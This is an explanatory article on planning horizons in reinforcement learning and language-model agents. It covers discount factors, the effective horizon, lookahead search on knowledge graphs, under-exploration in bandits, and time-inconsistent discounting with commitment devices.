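In simulations by Rathnam and colleagues, adding a fixed number of imaginary observations worked better than lowering the discount factor. Adjusting the number for each state and action reduced losses further.

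Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found that for agents that estimate values directly from experience, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to penalising large value estimates, apart from a change in the scale of the rewards. In small grid problems, a standard penalty on the size of the model's parameters (L2 regularisation) produced the same improvement. Both methods helped more when data were limited, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment.

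The results were more varied when Amit and colleagues trained simulated robots. With 200,000 steps of experience, discount factors around 0.99 worked best, and with less experience, lower factors generally did better. A factor of 0.99 is below the study's high setting of 0.999, but it still gives a horizon of about 100 steps.

Designers can also limit how many steps an agent simulates with its learned model, since errors accumulate with each step. This differs from lowering the discount factor, because the agent adds an estimate of all the rewards after the last simulated step. That estimate is weighted by γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor and H is the number of simulated steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. If the estimate is too high, nearly all of the error remains in the predicted return when the simulation is short.

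*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) argues for long simulations. Its agent learns several models from the same data and ends a simulation when their predictions differ too much. Simulations typically run for 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 data sets, the agent performed about as well as the leading methods that deliberately avoid unfamiliar actions, and it set new records on seven. Versions limited to short simulations failed because they greatly overestimated the value of their actions.

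## How far ahead agents must look in video games and graph searches

An agent with plenty of experience no longer needs a short horizon to protect it from errors in its model, but looking far ahead still takes a lot of computation. With 3 possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences. Yet learning programs master many video games of this length after a few million steps. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) found that this is likely because, in many games, an agent can choose the right action now without working out what it should do later.

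### Acting on random-play values

Laidlaw and colleagues collected 155 game environments with no randomness: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of computer-generated game levels) and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers listed every state of every environment, which let them calculate exact action values.

They then calculated the return that each action would bring if the agent chose all its later actions at random. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent that always takes the action with the highest such return plays optimally. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

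The machine from the first section has the same property. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Good machine is worth 16 to an owner who chooses at random, and a Worn one is worth 14. The random-play values are therefore:

- Good, gentle: 2 + 0.9 × 16 = 16.4
- Good, hard: 3 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.6
- Worn, gentle: 0 + 0.9 × 16 = 14.4
- Worn, hard: 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6

All four values rank the actions correctly, though they are lower than the true values, which assume good choices later. An owner who follows that ranking uses the machine gently at every step, even though each value assumes random use from the next step on.

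Such an agent is greedy about estimated long-run value, which is different from being myopic about reward. Random-play values account for wear, because a Worn machine yields less reward even when its owner chooses at random. The long-term option in the Harvard game would also have the higher random-play value, because choosing it adds the same amount to later rewards whatever the player does next.

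Random play is a poor guide when a good result depends on several precise moves. Suppose going left always earns 2, while going right earns 10 if the agent then makes three correct choices between two options, and nothing otherwise. Random choices succeed one time in eight, so going right has a random-play value of 1.25 and the agent goes left. If the agent instead tries every combination of its first two actions before playing at random, the best combination succeeds one time in four and has a value of 2.5, so the agent goes right.

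### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues built this extra search into an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step of the game, it works as follows:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that follow the sequence and then continue at random. Average the returns.
3. Fix the first action of the sequence with the highest average, and move on to the next step.

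With A actions and T steps per episode, GORP makes T decisions, each of which takes m episodes of T steps for every one of the Aᵏ sequences. The total is T² × Aᵏ × m steps, which equals T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon H is the smallest exponent of A with which GORP succeeds:

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of episodes per sequence that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon combines how many steps the agent must search exhaustively with how precisely it must estimate the values of random play. Searching one step further or playing A times as many episodes adds 1 to the exponent.

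A long delay before a reward does not necessarily lengthen the effective horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues compare a game that rewards every correct action immediately with one that pays the same rewards only at the end. The random-play values are the same in both games, so the effective horizon is short in both. A myopic agent, however, would learn nothing useful from the second game until its last step. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, random play rarely produces it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the game.

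The Atari game Freeway has three actions, and its effective horizon over the first 50 steps is at most 10.2. With that value, the formula gives about 180 million steps of experience, compared with more than 10²⁵ in the worst case for a game of that size. PPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The measure is better at ranking games by difficulty than at predicting the amount of experience needed. Among the games that each algorithm solved, the predicted amount of experience had a rank correlation with the actual amount of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. An older measure, which ignores all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, reached 0.69 and 0.58. The new measure's predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

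The researchers also used the effective horizon to predict whether an algorithm would solve each environment within 5 million steps, and were right for 86 per cent of them. Always predicting success would have been right for 61 per cent with PPO and 75 per cent with DQN. However, the researchers chose the cut-off that fitted the results best. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete description of the game, so it is more useful for explaining why learning succeeded than for planning a new project.

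### Games with chance, and a later use in mathematics

In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the same 155 environments. At every step, the game had a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half of the environments, acting on random-play values still earned at least 95 per cent of the best possible return.

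GORP solved only 26 of them, because it learns a fixed list of actions and cannot respond to chance events. The researchers therefore developed SQIRL, which trains a neural network to estimate random-play values and can choose actions based on its current state. SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO, although the researchers tuned its settings separately for each environment. It solved none that both DQN and PPO failed to solve. For SQIRL, the researchers replaced log_A m_k in the formula with log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest gap between the values of the best and next-best actions after k − 1 rounds of the Bellman update. A smaller gap requires more precise value estimates.

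He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, later found a class of problems in which acting on random-play values is always optimal. When a language model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, each word or part of a word is an action, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An action's random-play value is the probability of reaching a correct answer by continuing at random after it. This is above zero whenever some continuation is correct, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest value will reach a correct answer if one is possible. The proof requires every success to earn the same reward, which was not the case in the example with rewards of 2 and 10.

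He and colleagues based a training method on this result. On three sets of competition problems, a model with 8 billion parameters trained this way solved 8.2 percentage points more of the problems on the first attempt than with existing methods, and 16.8 points more when given 256 attempts. These gains are evidence that the method is useful in practice, but they are a weaker test of the theorem, because the method approximates the values and deliberately varies its choices.

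### Language models searching a knowledge graph

The game-playing agents can choose one step at a time because the values they compare include later rewards. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models reasoning step by step use scores that leave out later rewards. They tested this on knowledge graphs, networks of facts in which links such as "directed by" connect people, places and things. The agent starts at something named in a question and follows links to find the answer. The graph always contained a path to the answer, and the agent could see every link leading from its position.

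Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing links:

- **Single step:** take the link with the highest immediate score.
- **Beam search:** keep the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far, extend each by one link, and again keep the best eight.
- **Lookahead:** follow each possible link for two steps in all, then take the first link of the path with the highest total.
- **FLARE:** simulate 16 paths of up to three links and have a language model score each path as a whole. Each first link receives the average score of the paths through it, and the agent takes the best one.

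The researchers also looked for traps among the possible first links. A trap was a link that had one of the highest immediate scores but led to a part of the graph from which the answer was unreachable or much further away than it was through another link. They identified traps from the graph and the scores, without running any agents. Each question they used also had at least one first link that was not a trap.

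| Strategy | Took a trap first | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error | Accuracy on the hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The first three columns of figures are averages over three sets of questions. The last column is an average over four language models and two agent designs on the CWQ set.

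Looking ahead clearly reduced the number of traps taken. But beam search took more traps than single-step choice and was still more accurate, so the trap rate alone does not determine how well a strategy does. Some traps only lengthen the path, and beam search keeps other paths open.

Wang and colleagues then tested how much the first choice mattered by forcing it. The strategies got equal results when they all had to start with a correct link, and they all failed when they had to start with a trap. The researchers conclude that early mistakes cause most of the failures. However, they describe this test only in words, and a trap that cuts off the answer is bound to cause failure. The first choice is also a large part of the task, because CWQ questions typically need only two to four links.

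### Three propositions about worst cases

Wang and colleagues support their argument with three propositions. Suppose the question asks in which country a film's director was born. The film's "country" link scores 0.9 because it looks relevant, but it leads to the country where the film was made, which is a dead end. The "director" link scores 0.5 and leads to the director, whose country of birth is one link further on.

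An agent that picks the option with the highest score follows "country" and fails. More generally, by the first proposition, whenever an agent scores one action above another, there is some environment in which the higher-scoring action earns nothing and the other earns an arbitrarily large reward.

Beam search can fail in the same way. If eight or more links from the film score above 0.5, a search that keeps eight paths drops "director" at the first step. According to the second proposition, every fixed number of paths is too small in some environment.

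The third proposition is that looking one step further can be enough. An agent that checks where each link leads next finds the country of birth. In some environments, such an agent does as well as possible while every agent that relies on the immediate scores earns nothing.

These results show what can happen but not how often. Lookahead also has bad cases. Wang and colleagues prove that, in an episode of N steps, an agent that adds up only the next k rewards can miss the largest possible reward at least (N − 1)/(k + 1) times, rounded down. In an episode of 101 steps, that is 33 times for an agent that looks two steps ahead and 10 times for one that looks nine steps ahead.

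The propositions also depend on scores that do not reliably predict later reward. Correct action values would avoid the problem, and in two thirds of the games that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, even values computed from random play were good enough.

### What language models do with their reasoning

Wang and colleagues assume that a model reasoning step by step chooses the action with the best immediate score, but a model can also write about later consequences before it chooses. Their results in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, give a reason to doubt the assumption. A standard method that alternates reasoning and acting completed 61.3 per cent of the tasks. FLARE completed 77.8 per cent, but a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4 per cent, a difference of less than one task out of 200.

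The language models in the graph experiments were also old by 2026. The default was LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the largest models tested were LLaMA 70B and GPT-4o, from the same year. FLARE helped these larger models too. With one of the two agent designs, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on CWQ from 58.2 to 73.6 per cent.

A study of newer models partly supports the assumption. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They analysed the 14 models whose complete reasoning they could read, which excluded closed models such as GPT-5. From nearly 10,000 reasoning traces, they extracted the moves and replies the models had considered.

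The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, whereas earlier research estimated 4 to 6 for people. Models that considered more alternatives for their next move won more often, but looking deeper brought no further benefit. Chen and colleagues also tried to predict each move, first from everything in the model's written search and then from only the positions immediately after each candidate move. On turns where only one of the two predictions was right, the one based on immediate positions was right 1,236 times and the one based on the full search 512 times. The results of removing selected paragraphs from the reasoning also suggested that the deeper parts had little influence on the choice.

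The simpler rule that Chen and colleagues call "myopic" scores positions by features such as three unblocked pieces in a row, which are useful because they may lead to a win. It therefore takes some account of the future, unlike a rule based only on immediate reward, which would be zero until someone wins. Chen and colleagues found that the models made little use of their written lookahead, not that the models ignored the future altogether.

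Other tests show that newer models can produce long plans that work. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 newly generated planning problems and checked every plan with a separate program. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three specialised planning programs solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the correct plans had more than 200 steps. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

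In some of these problems, a short-sighted choice can make the goal impossible to reach. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path and has to pick up enough spanners to tighten the nuts at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems. In Sokoban, where a badly pushed box can become stuck for good, it solved only 15 of 45, and the best planning program solved 22.

A correct long plan does not prove that a model searched far ahead, because the model may have used a general recipe. Corrêa and colleagues found that in block-stacking problems, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table first and then built the required stacks. This recipe wastes moves but avoids most of the difficult choices. The results still show that at least some language models can do more than pick whichever next step looks best.

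### Acting on one step of a plan or all of it

FLARE looks several links ahead but takes only the next one, then plans again from its new position. Wang and colleagues chose this design because a language model's scores for simulated paths contain errors. Replanning lets the agent use new simulations to correct its course after an early error, which it would otherwise carry through to the end of the path.

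In ALFWorld, FLARE completed 77.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with 73.5 per cent for a similar search that committed to its whole plan. The difference, about nine tasks in 200, could easily be due to chance.

Frequent replanning does not always justify the extra computation. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared agents that chose one database query or search at a time with agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when a step failed. They tested four language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, on questions that included two of the sets Wang and colleagues used. Neither approach was consistently more accurate, but choosing one step at a time generally used two to three times as many input tokens, the units of text a model reads.

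On one set of questions, Gemini-3-Flash was 69.1 per cent accurate when it chose one step at a time, compared with 84.5 per cent when it wrote full plans. It repeated an identical query in 29 per cent of these questions when choosing one step at a time, compared with 2 per cent with full plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the rest of the plan after a failure encourages a model to change its approach. But on another set, Qwen3 was 9.8 percentage points more accurate when it chose one step at a time.

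This suggests that an agent can safely keep to a plan when its tools behave predictably and it revises the plan after a failure. It does not test FLARE directly, because the agents that chose one step at a time did not have to simulate what would follow.

The choice is harder when the agent cannot see everything it needs to know. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared long plans based on guesses about unseen parts of the environment with plans that covered only what the agent had observed. Across three language models, the two strategies were about equally accurate. Planning only for what had been observed led to fewer failed attempts but needed more calls to the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a similar trade-off across many planning methods, in which committing to a plan early keeps a long task coherent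 but makes the agent more vulnerable to surprises.

### Myopia and under-exploration

Researchers also use the word "greedy" for an agent that explores too little. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave language models a row of buttons, each with a random reward that varied around its own fixed average. Pressing one button did not change the rewards any button would give later, so an agent that knew the averages could have been myopic without losing any reward. However, the models had to learn the averages by trying the buttons.

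The models, three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, settled too early on the best button they had found. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent.

The largest model did this even when it had worked out a better choice. Schmied and colleagues told it to use a standard rule that adds a bonus to each button's average reward, with a larger bonus for buttons it had tried less often. It correctly identified the button the rule recommended 87 per cent of the time, but even then it was nearly three times as likely to press the best button tried so far as the recommended one.

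Giving agents the missing information helps distinguish this problem from myopia. When the largest model had to try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the standard rule. The agents searching knowledge graphs could already see every available link and its score, but they still chose traps because the scores did not reflect where the links led.

A learner trained to maximise only the next reward gains nothing by trying a button that currently looks worse, since any benefit from what it learns comes later. A designer can correct for this by rewarding exploration directly. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model with an extra reward for pressing untried buttons, the share of buttons it tried rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

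## Commitment when preferences change over time

An agent that replans after every step may drop its earlier plan because it has learned something new, because its first calculation was wrong, or simply because one of the rewards is now closer. The last case is time inconsistency, in which the agent ranks the same future options differently as they draw near, without any new information. Many players of the Harvard game did badly because they could not work out the payoffs, but a time-inconsistent agent can know every payoff and still end up with a result it wanted to avoid. A commitment may help such an agent even when nobody else predicts or reacts to its policy.

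### How weights depend on delay

The discount factor used so far gives exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has the weight γᵗ. Two other rules are common in models of people and animals:

- **Hyperbolic discounting** gives the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k makes the agent more short-sighted.
- **Quasi-hyperbolic discounting** gives an immediate reward the weight 1 and any later reward the weight σγᵗ. The number σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures the bias towards the present. A value of 1 means no bias.

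| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, σ = 0.5, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.5 |

All three rules halve the value of a reward that is one step away. The exponential agent halves it again for each further step. The hyperbolic agent also discounts it for each further step, but by a smaller fraction each time. This quasi-hyperbolic agent applies no further discount after the first step.

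Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if the weight an agent gives to future utility depends only on delay, exponential discounting is the only rule under which the agent will always keep to its plan when it reconsiders. Suppose that in 1956 a person decides how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. The decision depends on the ratio of the weights for delays of two years and one year. In 1957 it depends on the ratio for one year and no delay. The person will make the same decision both times, whatever the options, only if the two ratios are equal. The same is true for every pair of neighbouring years, so each extra year of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, as exponential discounting does.

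The result does not apply to weights attached to a calendar date. Strotz's example is champagne on one's birthday, which may be worth more than champagne on another day. That extra value does not change as the birthday approaches, so it causes no reversal.

Even with exponential discounting, an agent's preferences can reverse if its discount factor changes over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent can receive a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95 and it prefers the 110, but at step 1 the factor has fallen to 0.75 and it prefers the 100.

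### Ten tomorrow or fifteen the day after

The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table halves every delayed reward. Suppose it can have 10 on day 1 or 15 on day 2. On day 0 both rewards are delayed, so the agent values the 10 at 5 and the 15 at 7.5, and prefers to wait for the 15. On day 1 the 10 is immediate and worth 10, while the 15 is still worth 7.5, so the agent takes the 10.

What happens depends on what the agent knows about itself and whether it can bind itself:

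- A **naive** agent assumes on day 0 that it will carry out its plan. It intends to wait, then takes the 10.
- A **sophisticated** agent foresees the switch and chooses its present action accordingly. Here it has nothing useful to do on day 0, so it also ends up with the 10, but without being surprised.
- A **precommitted** agent fixes its policy on day 0 according to that day's preferences. It gets the 15.

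Commitment raises the value of the outcome, as judged on day 0, from 5 to 7.5, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 2.5 on day 0 to bind itself. It could instead promise up to 5 of the 15, because a loss on day 2 also counts half as much on day 0. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it doesn't expect to abandon its plan.

A penalty for taking the 10 would work too. It must exceed 2.5 if the agent incurs it immediately on day 1, or 5 if the agent incurs it later.

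An agent that discounts exponentially doesn't need to commit in advance, because it ranks the two rewards the same way on both days. It waits for the 15 if its discount factor is above 2/3 and takes the 10 if the factor is lower. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove more generally that the naive, sophisticated and precommitted policies all coincide with the ordinary optimal policy when discounting is exponential.

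People do pay for commitments. Strotz had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, which cost him some interest. He also mentions Christmas clubs, savings schemes that many people joined despite their low returns. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) take the use of such devices as evidence that people are at least partly sophisticated. They think people are also partly naive, because many repeatedly give in to a temptation while predicting that they will resist it tomorrow.

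### Foresight without commitment

An agent that foresees its own lapses can avoid wasting effort. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent with hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t) receives a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, then −16 for exercising, and then 30 from the benefits of exercise. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. The naive agent buys a membership it never uses. The sophisticated agent, which foresees this, does not buy one, and the precommitted agent buys it and exercises.

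Foreseeing one's own impatience can also make a person worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a free ticket for one of four films, shown on successive Saturdays and worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person halves the value of anything that is not immediate. A naive person skips the first two films, expecting to wait for the 13, but takes the 8 on the third Saturday because it is more than half of 13. A person who foresees that choice would take the 5 on the second Saturday, because it is more than half of 8. Foreseeing that too, the person takes the 3 on the first Saturday, because it is more than half of 5.

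A sophisticated person reasons backwards. Because they would take the 8 in week 3, waiting in week 2 is worth only 4, so they would take the 5. Waiting in week 1 is therefore worth only 2.5, so they take the 3 at once. With a commitment device in week 1, they would choose the last film, which is worth 6.5 to them at that time, 3.5 more than the film they take without one.

The result is different if the same person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. Each week, the naive person prefers to write it the following week, and so misses the best film. The sophisticated person foresees that waiting beyond the second week would lead to missing the best film, and so writes the report in the second week.

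| Problem | Naive | Sophisticated | Precommitted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on day 1 or 15 on day 2 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | gets the 15 |
| Gym | joins but never exercises | does not join | joins and exercises |
| One free film | sees the film worth 8 | sees the film worth 3 | sees the film worth 13 |
| One report to write | misses the film worth 13 | misses the film worth 5 | misses the film worth 5 |

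In the last row, being able to commit gives no better result than foresight alone. Writing the report at once would have meant missing only the film worth 3, but even the precommitted person puts it off for a week, because their bias affects the choice they make on the day they commit. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in one-off tasks of this kind, sophisticated people never act later than naive ones. Sophistication can leave a person with a worse undiscounted total when the reward is immediate, but never when the sacrifice is immediate, as it is with the report.

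### Why the Bellman equation fails

Ordinary dynamic programming relies on the Bellman equation, which discounts the best value available in the next state and so assumes that the agent will rank its options there as it ranks them now. In the example with 10 and 15, the best value on day 1 is 10, which is discounted to 5 on day 0. But the plan the agent ranks highest on day 0 is worth 7.5 on that day, and it requires an action that the agent will rank lower on day 1.

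The calculation fails even for a fixed policy, where there is nothing to choose. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, the value of a stream of rewards is

r₀ + σγr₁ + σγ²r₂ + …

If we instead add γ times the next state's value to r₀, we get

r₀ + γr₁ + σγ²r₂ + …

The next state's value includes r₁ in full, because r₁ will be immediate by then, so the sum is too large by (1 − σ)γr₁.

Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, shows how a precommitted agent can get round the problem. Seen from the first step, the factor σ applies equally to all later rewards, so it cannot affect how the agent ranks different ways of continuing. The best continuation is therefore the ordinary best policy for an exponential agent with the factor γ. Only the first action is special. It maximises

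(1 − σ) × immediate reward + σ × ordinary action value

Eshwar presents this structure as new, but *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) had already derived it for a precommitted investor, who makes one special choice in the first period and then invests like an exponential discounter.

Suppose we apply the rule to the machine from the first section, with γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. With a Good machine, hard use followed by the ordinary best policy is worth 3 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 18 = 11.1, and gentle use is worth 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 11. A precommitted owner therefore uses the machine hard once, restores it, and uses it gently from then on. A naive owner makes the same plan, but the next day the machine is Worn, and another day of hard use is worth 9.1 while restoring it is worth 9. The naive owner therefore puts off the restoration every day. Valued from the first day,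 the naive owner's actual rewards are worth 7.5, so commitment would have added 3.6.

For a sophisticated owner, the outcome depends on how the owner expects to use the machine later. If the owner expects to use it hard on all later days, hard use is slightly better today as well, and the expectation comes true. If the owner instead believes that a single lapse will lead to hard use for ever, gentle use of a Good machine is worth 11 and a lapse 7.5, so the owner keeps using it gently. This is a grim trigger that the owner applies to their own later behaviour, and it needs no outside commitment device.

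### Algorithms for agents that do not discount exponentially

Eshwar gives two algorithms that learn from samples, without a model of the environment. One estimates the value of a given policy and subtracts the excess described above. The other, QH Q-learning, finds the best precommitted policy by keeping two tables. The first table holds ordinary action values, learned by Q-learning. The second combines those values with the immediate rewards, using the formula for the first action. Eshwar proves that both algorithms converge to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The policy-evaluation algorithm also needs data that cover the actions the policy takes. QH Q-learning samples every action in every state in each round, which is easy in a simulator but not for an agent learning from a single stream of experience.

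The only experiments used a shop that can stock up to two items. An item costs 5 and sells for 9, and each unsold item costs 2 to store. Demand is two items 50 per cent of the time, one item 30 per cent and none 20 per cent. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.3, the best policy orders one item on the first day if the shop is empty, and none otherwise. From the second day on, it always fills the shop. QH Q-learning found this policy. The test confirms the derivation, but it has only three states and so gives little evidence about larger problems. The algorithm also doesn't make the agent keep to the policy, and an agent free to choose again on the second day would treat that day as a new first day.

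Policies for other kinds of agent are harder to compute. Under hyperbolic discounting, the relative weights of two future rewards change as they approach, so a precommitted agent may have to act differently in the same state depending on how much time has passed. Skalse and Abate show that in some problems, no policy that ignores elapsed time is optimal for such an agent. They also note that there is generally no one-step equation like Bellman's for naive and sophisticated agents. Gan and colleagues treat each time step as a separate player with its own discount factor and look for a policy that no player would gain by deviating from. They prove that finding one can take time exponential in the size of the problem, whereas a problem with one constant discount factor can be solved in polynomial time.

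Averaging exponentially discounted values can approximate hyperbolic ones. If γ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average of γᵗ is exactly 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic weight for k = 1. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes a practical method that learns action values for a limited number of discount factors and takes their weighted average.

### Simulated agents and simulated people

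An early simulation showed the naive agent delaying endlessly. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave agents that knew their environment a choice at each step between an immediate reward of 4 and one more move along a path that yielded 1,000 after six moves. Over 200 steps, agents that always followed the path collected 33,000, and those that always took the immediate reward collected 792.

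Exponential agents always kept to their plans. Those with high discount factors followed the path, and those with low ones took the immediate reward. Most hyperbolic agents were also consistent, because one option was better for them from every distance. But at one setting, the hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take the immediate reward once more and then start along the path, so it never started and earned 792.

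Another agent used weights that depended on the date, falling as a power of the time since the start. It became more farsighted over time. It took the immediate reward for about 100 steps, gradually changed over to the path, and earned 15,412 without breaking a plan. Its behaviour changed even though its ranking of any two dated rewards stayed the same, as Strotz's distinction between dates and delays implies.

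If people discount hyperbolically, a program that tries to help them might need to model this. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, studied an AI that makes a person temporarily more farsighted to encourage them to pursue a distant goal, such as recovering through physical therapy, instead of a nearer distraction. Failing to intervene when the person needs it is worse than intervening unnecessarily, which only annoys them.

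Moore and colleagues propose that the AI treat the person as an exponential discounter with the factor 1/(1 + k). A hyperbolic discounter marks a reward down by this factor over the first step of delay and less steeply over later steps, so applying it at every step makes the person look at least as short-sighted as they are. The researchers prove that an AI using this model never misses a needed intervention, if it also assumes that interventions are fully effective, the environment and the person contain no randomness, and there are no rewards along the way.

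The two models lead to different actions mainly when both rewards are several steps away. Suppose k = 1, the distraction is worth 0.6 and is three steps away, and the goal is worth 1 and is four steps away. The hyperbolic person values them at 0.15 and 0.2 and heads for the goal. The exponential model gives 0.075 and 0.0625, so the AI expects the person to choose the distraction and intervenes unnecessarily. If the distraction is available immediately and the goal one step later, both models give 0.6 and 0.5, and the AI is right to intervene.

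In simulations on 1,000 random problems, an AI with a hyperbolic model did as well as one with perfect knowledge, as long as it knew how actions changed the state. When the AI had to learn this from experience, the exponential model did better. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately, but its remaining errors led to more missed interventions, and it took far more computing time. As with short planning horizons, a deliberately simplified model did better when data were scarce. However, the researchers simulated all the people, did not model preference reversals, and did not let the AI offer a commitment, so their results concern how to predict short-sighted people and don't address whether to bind them.

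### Whose preferences should count?

The case for commitment so far rests on the agent's preferences at the time it commits. On day 0, being bound to wait for the 15 is worth 2.5 to the agent. On day 1, it leaves the agent 2.5 worse off, because the agent must give up an immediate 10 for something it now values at 7.5. It is not obvious why the earlier judgment should prevail. Strotz compared a person over time to a series of different people, and thought the ethical question might have no answer. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, quote later economists who share this doubt. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer object to a planner who protects the interests of former selves that no longer exist, and Ariel Rubinstein asks why the first self's utility should be the basis for judging welfare.

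O'Donoghue and Rabin reply by judging outcomes from an imaginary period before any decision, in which the person weighs all later periods equally. This means comparing undiscounted totals, so 15 is better than 10. They reject the stricter test that every period's self must gain, because it often leaves two outcomes unranked even when only one self out of many prefers the worse one.

This does not fully answer the objection. The agent on day 0 halves both rewards, so it ranks them as the undiscounted totals do, and a critic who gives day 0 no special authority need not accept the totals either. But the totals can differ from the earlier agent's preferences. The person who commits in week 1 to writing the report in week 2 is following their own preferences at the time, yet even that delay is a mistake when judged by the totals. Strotz similarly would trust people to bind themselves about periods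 starting a couple of years away, but was wary of commitments that bring immediate pleasure and harm later.

Caliendo and Findley offer a reply that favours no particular day. Suppose the choice between 10 and 15 recurs. A tree bears one fruit a day, worth 10 if the agent eats it at once and 15 if it ripens until the next day. The last fruit appears on the day before the tree dies. Without commitment, a sophisticated agent eats every fruit unripe. With commitment, it always waits, so the agent on day 1 gets nothing that day but 15 on every later day. In day 1's terms:

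| Days | Value with commitment | Value without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 20 |

The agent might lose by the commitment only on day 1. From four days onward, it therefore prefers commitment on every day, and the earlier self no longer has to overrule a later one. The same is true of the machine. The precommitted owner has to restore it on the second day, when restoring it is worth 9 to the owner and endless hard use would be worth only 5.5.

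The agreement is limited because each day the agent would most like to make an exception for that day and keep the rule on all the others. The disagreement also remains when there is only a single choice between 10 and 15.

### The cost of being bound

Strotz thought the puzzle was why people do not commit themselves more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes it valuable to keep options open.

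Suppose there is a chance q that the 15 will fall through, and the agent will learn on day 1 whether it has. If the agent has irrevocably given up the 10, the commitment is worth 7.5 × (1 − q) on day 0. Not committing is worth 5, because the agent will take the 10 whether or not the 15 falls through. Commitment is therefore worse if q is above 1/3. The threshold is the same for undiscounted totals, because the expected value of waiting, 15 × (1 − q), is less than 10 when q is above 1/3.

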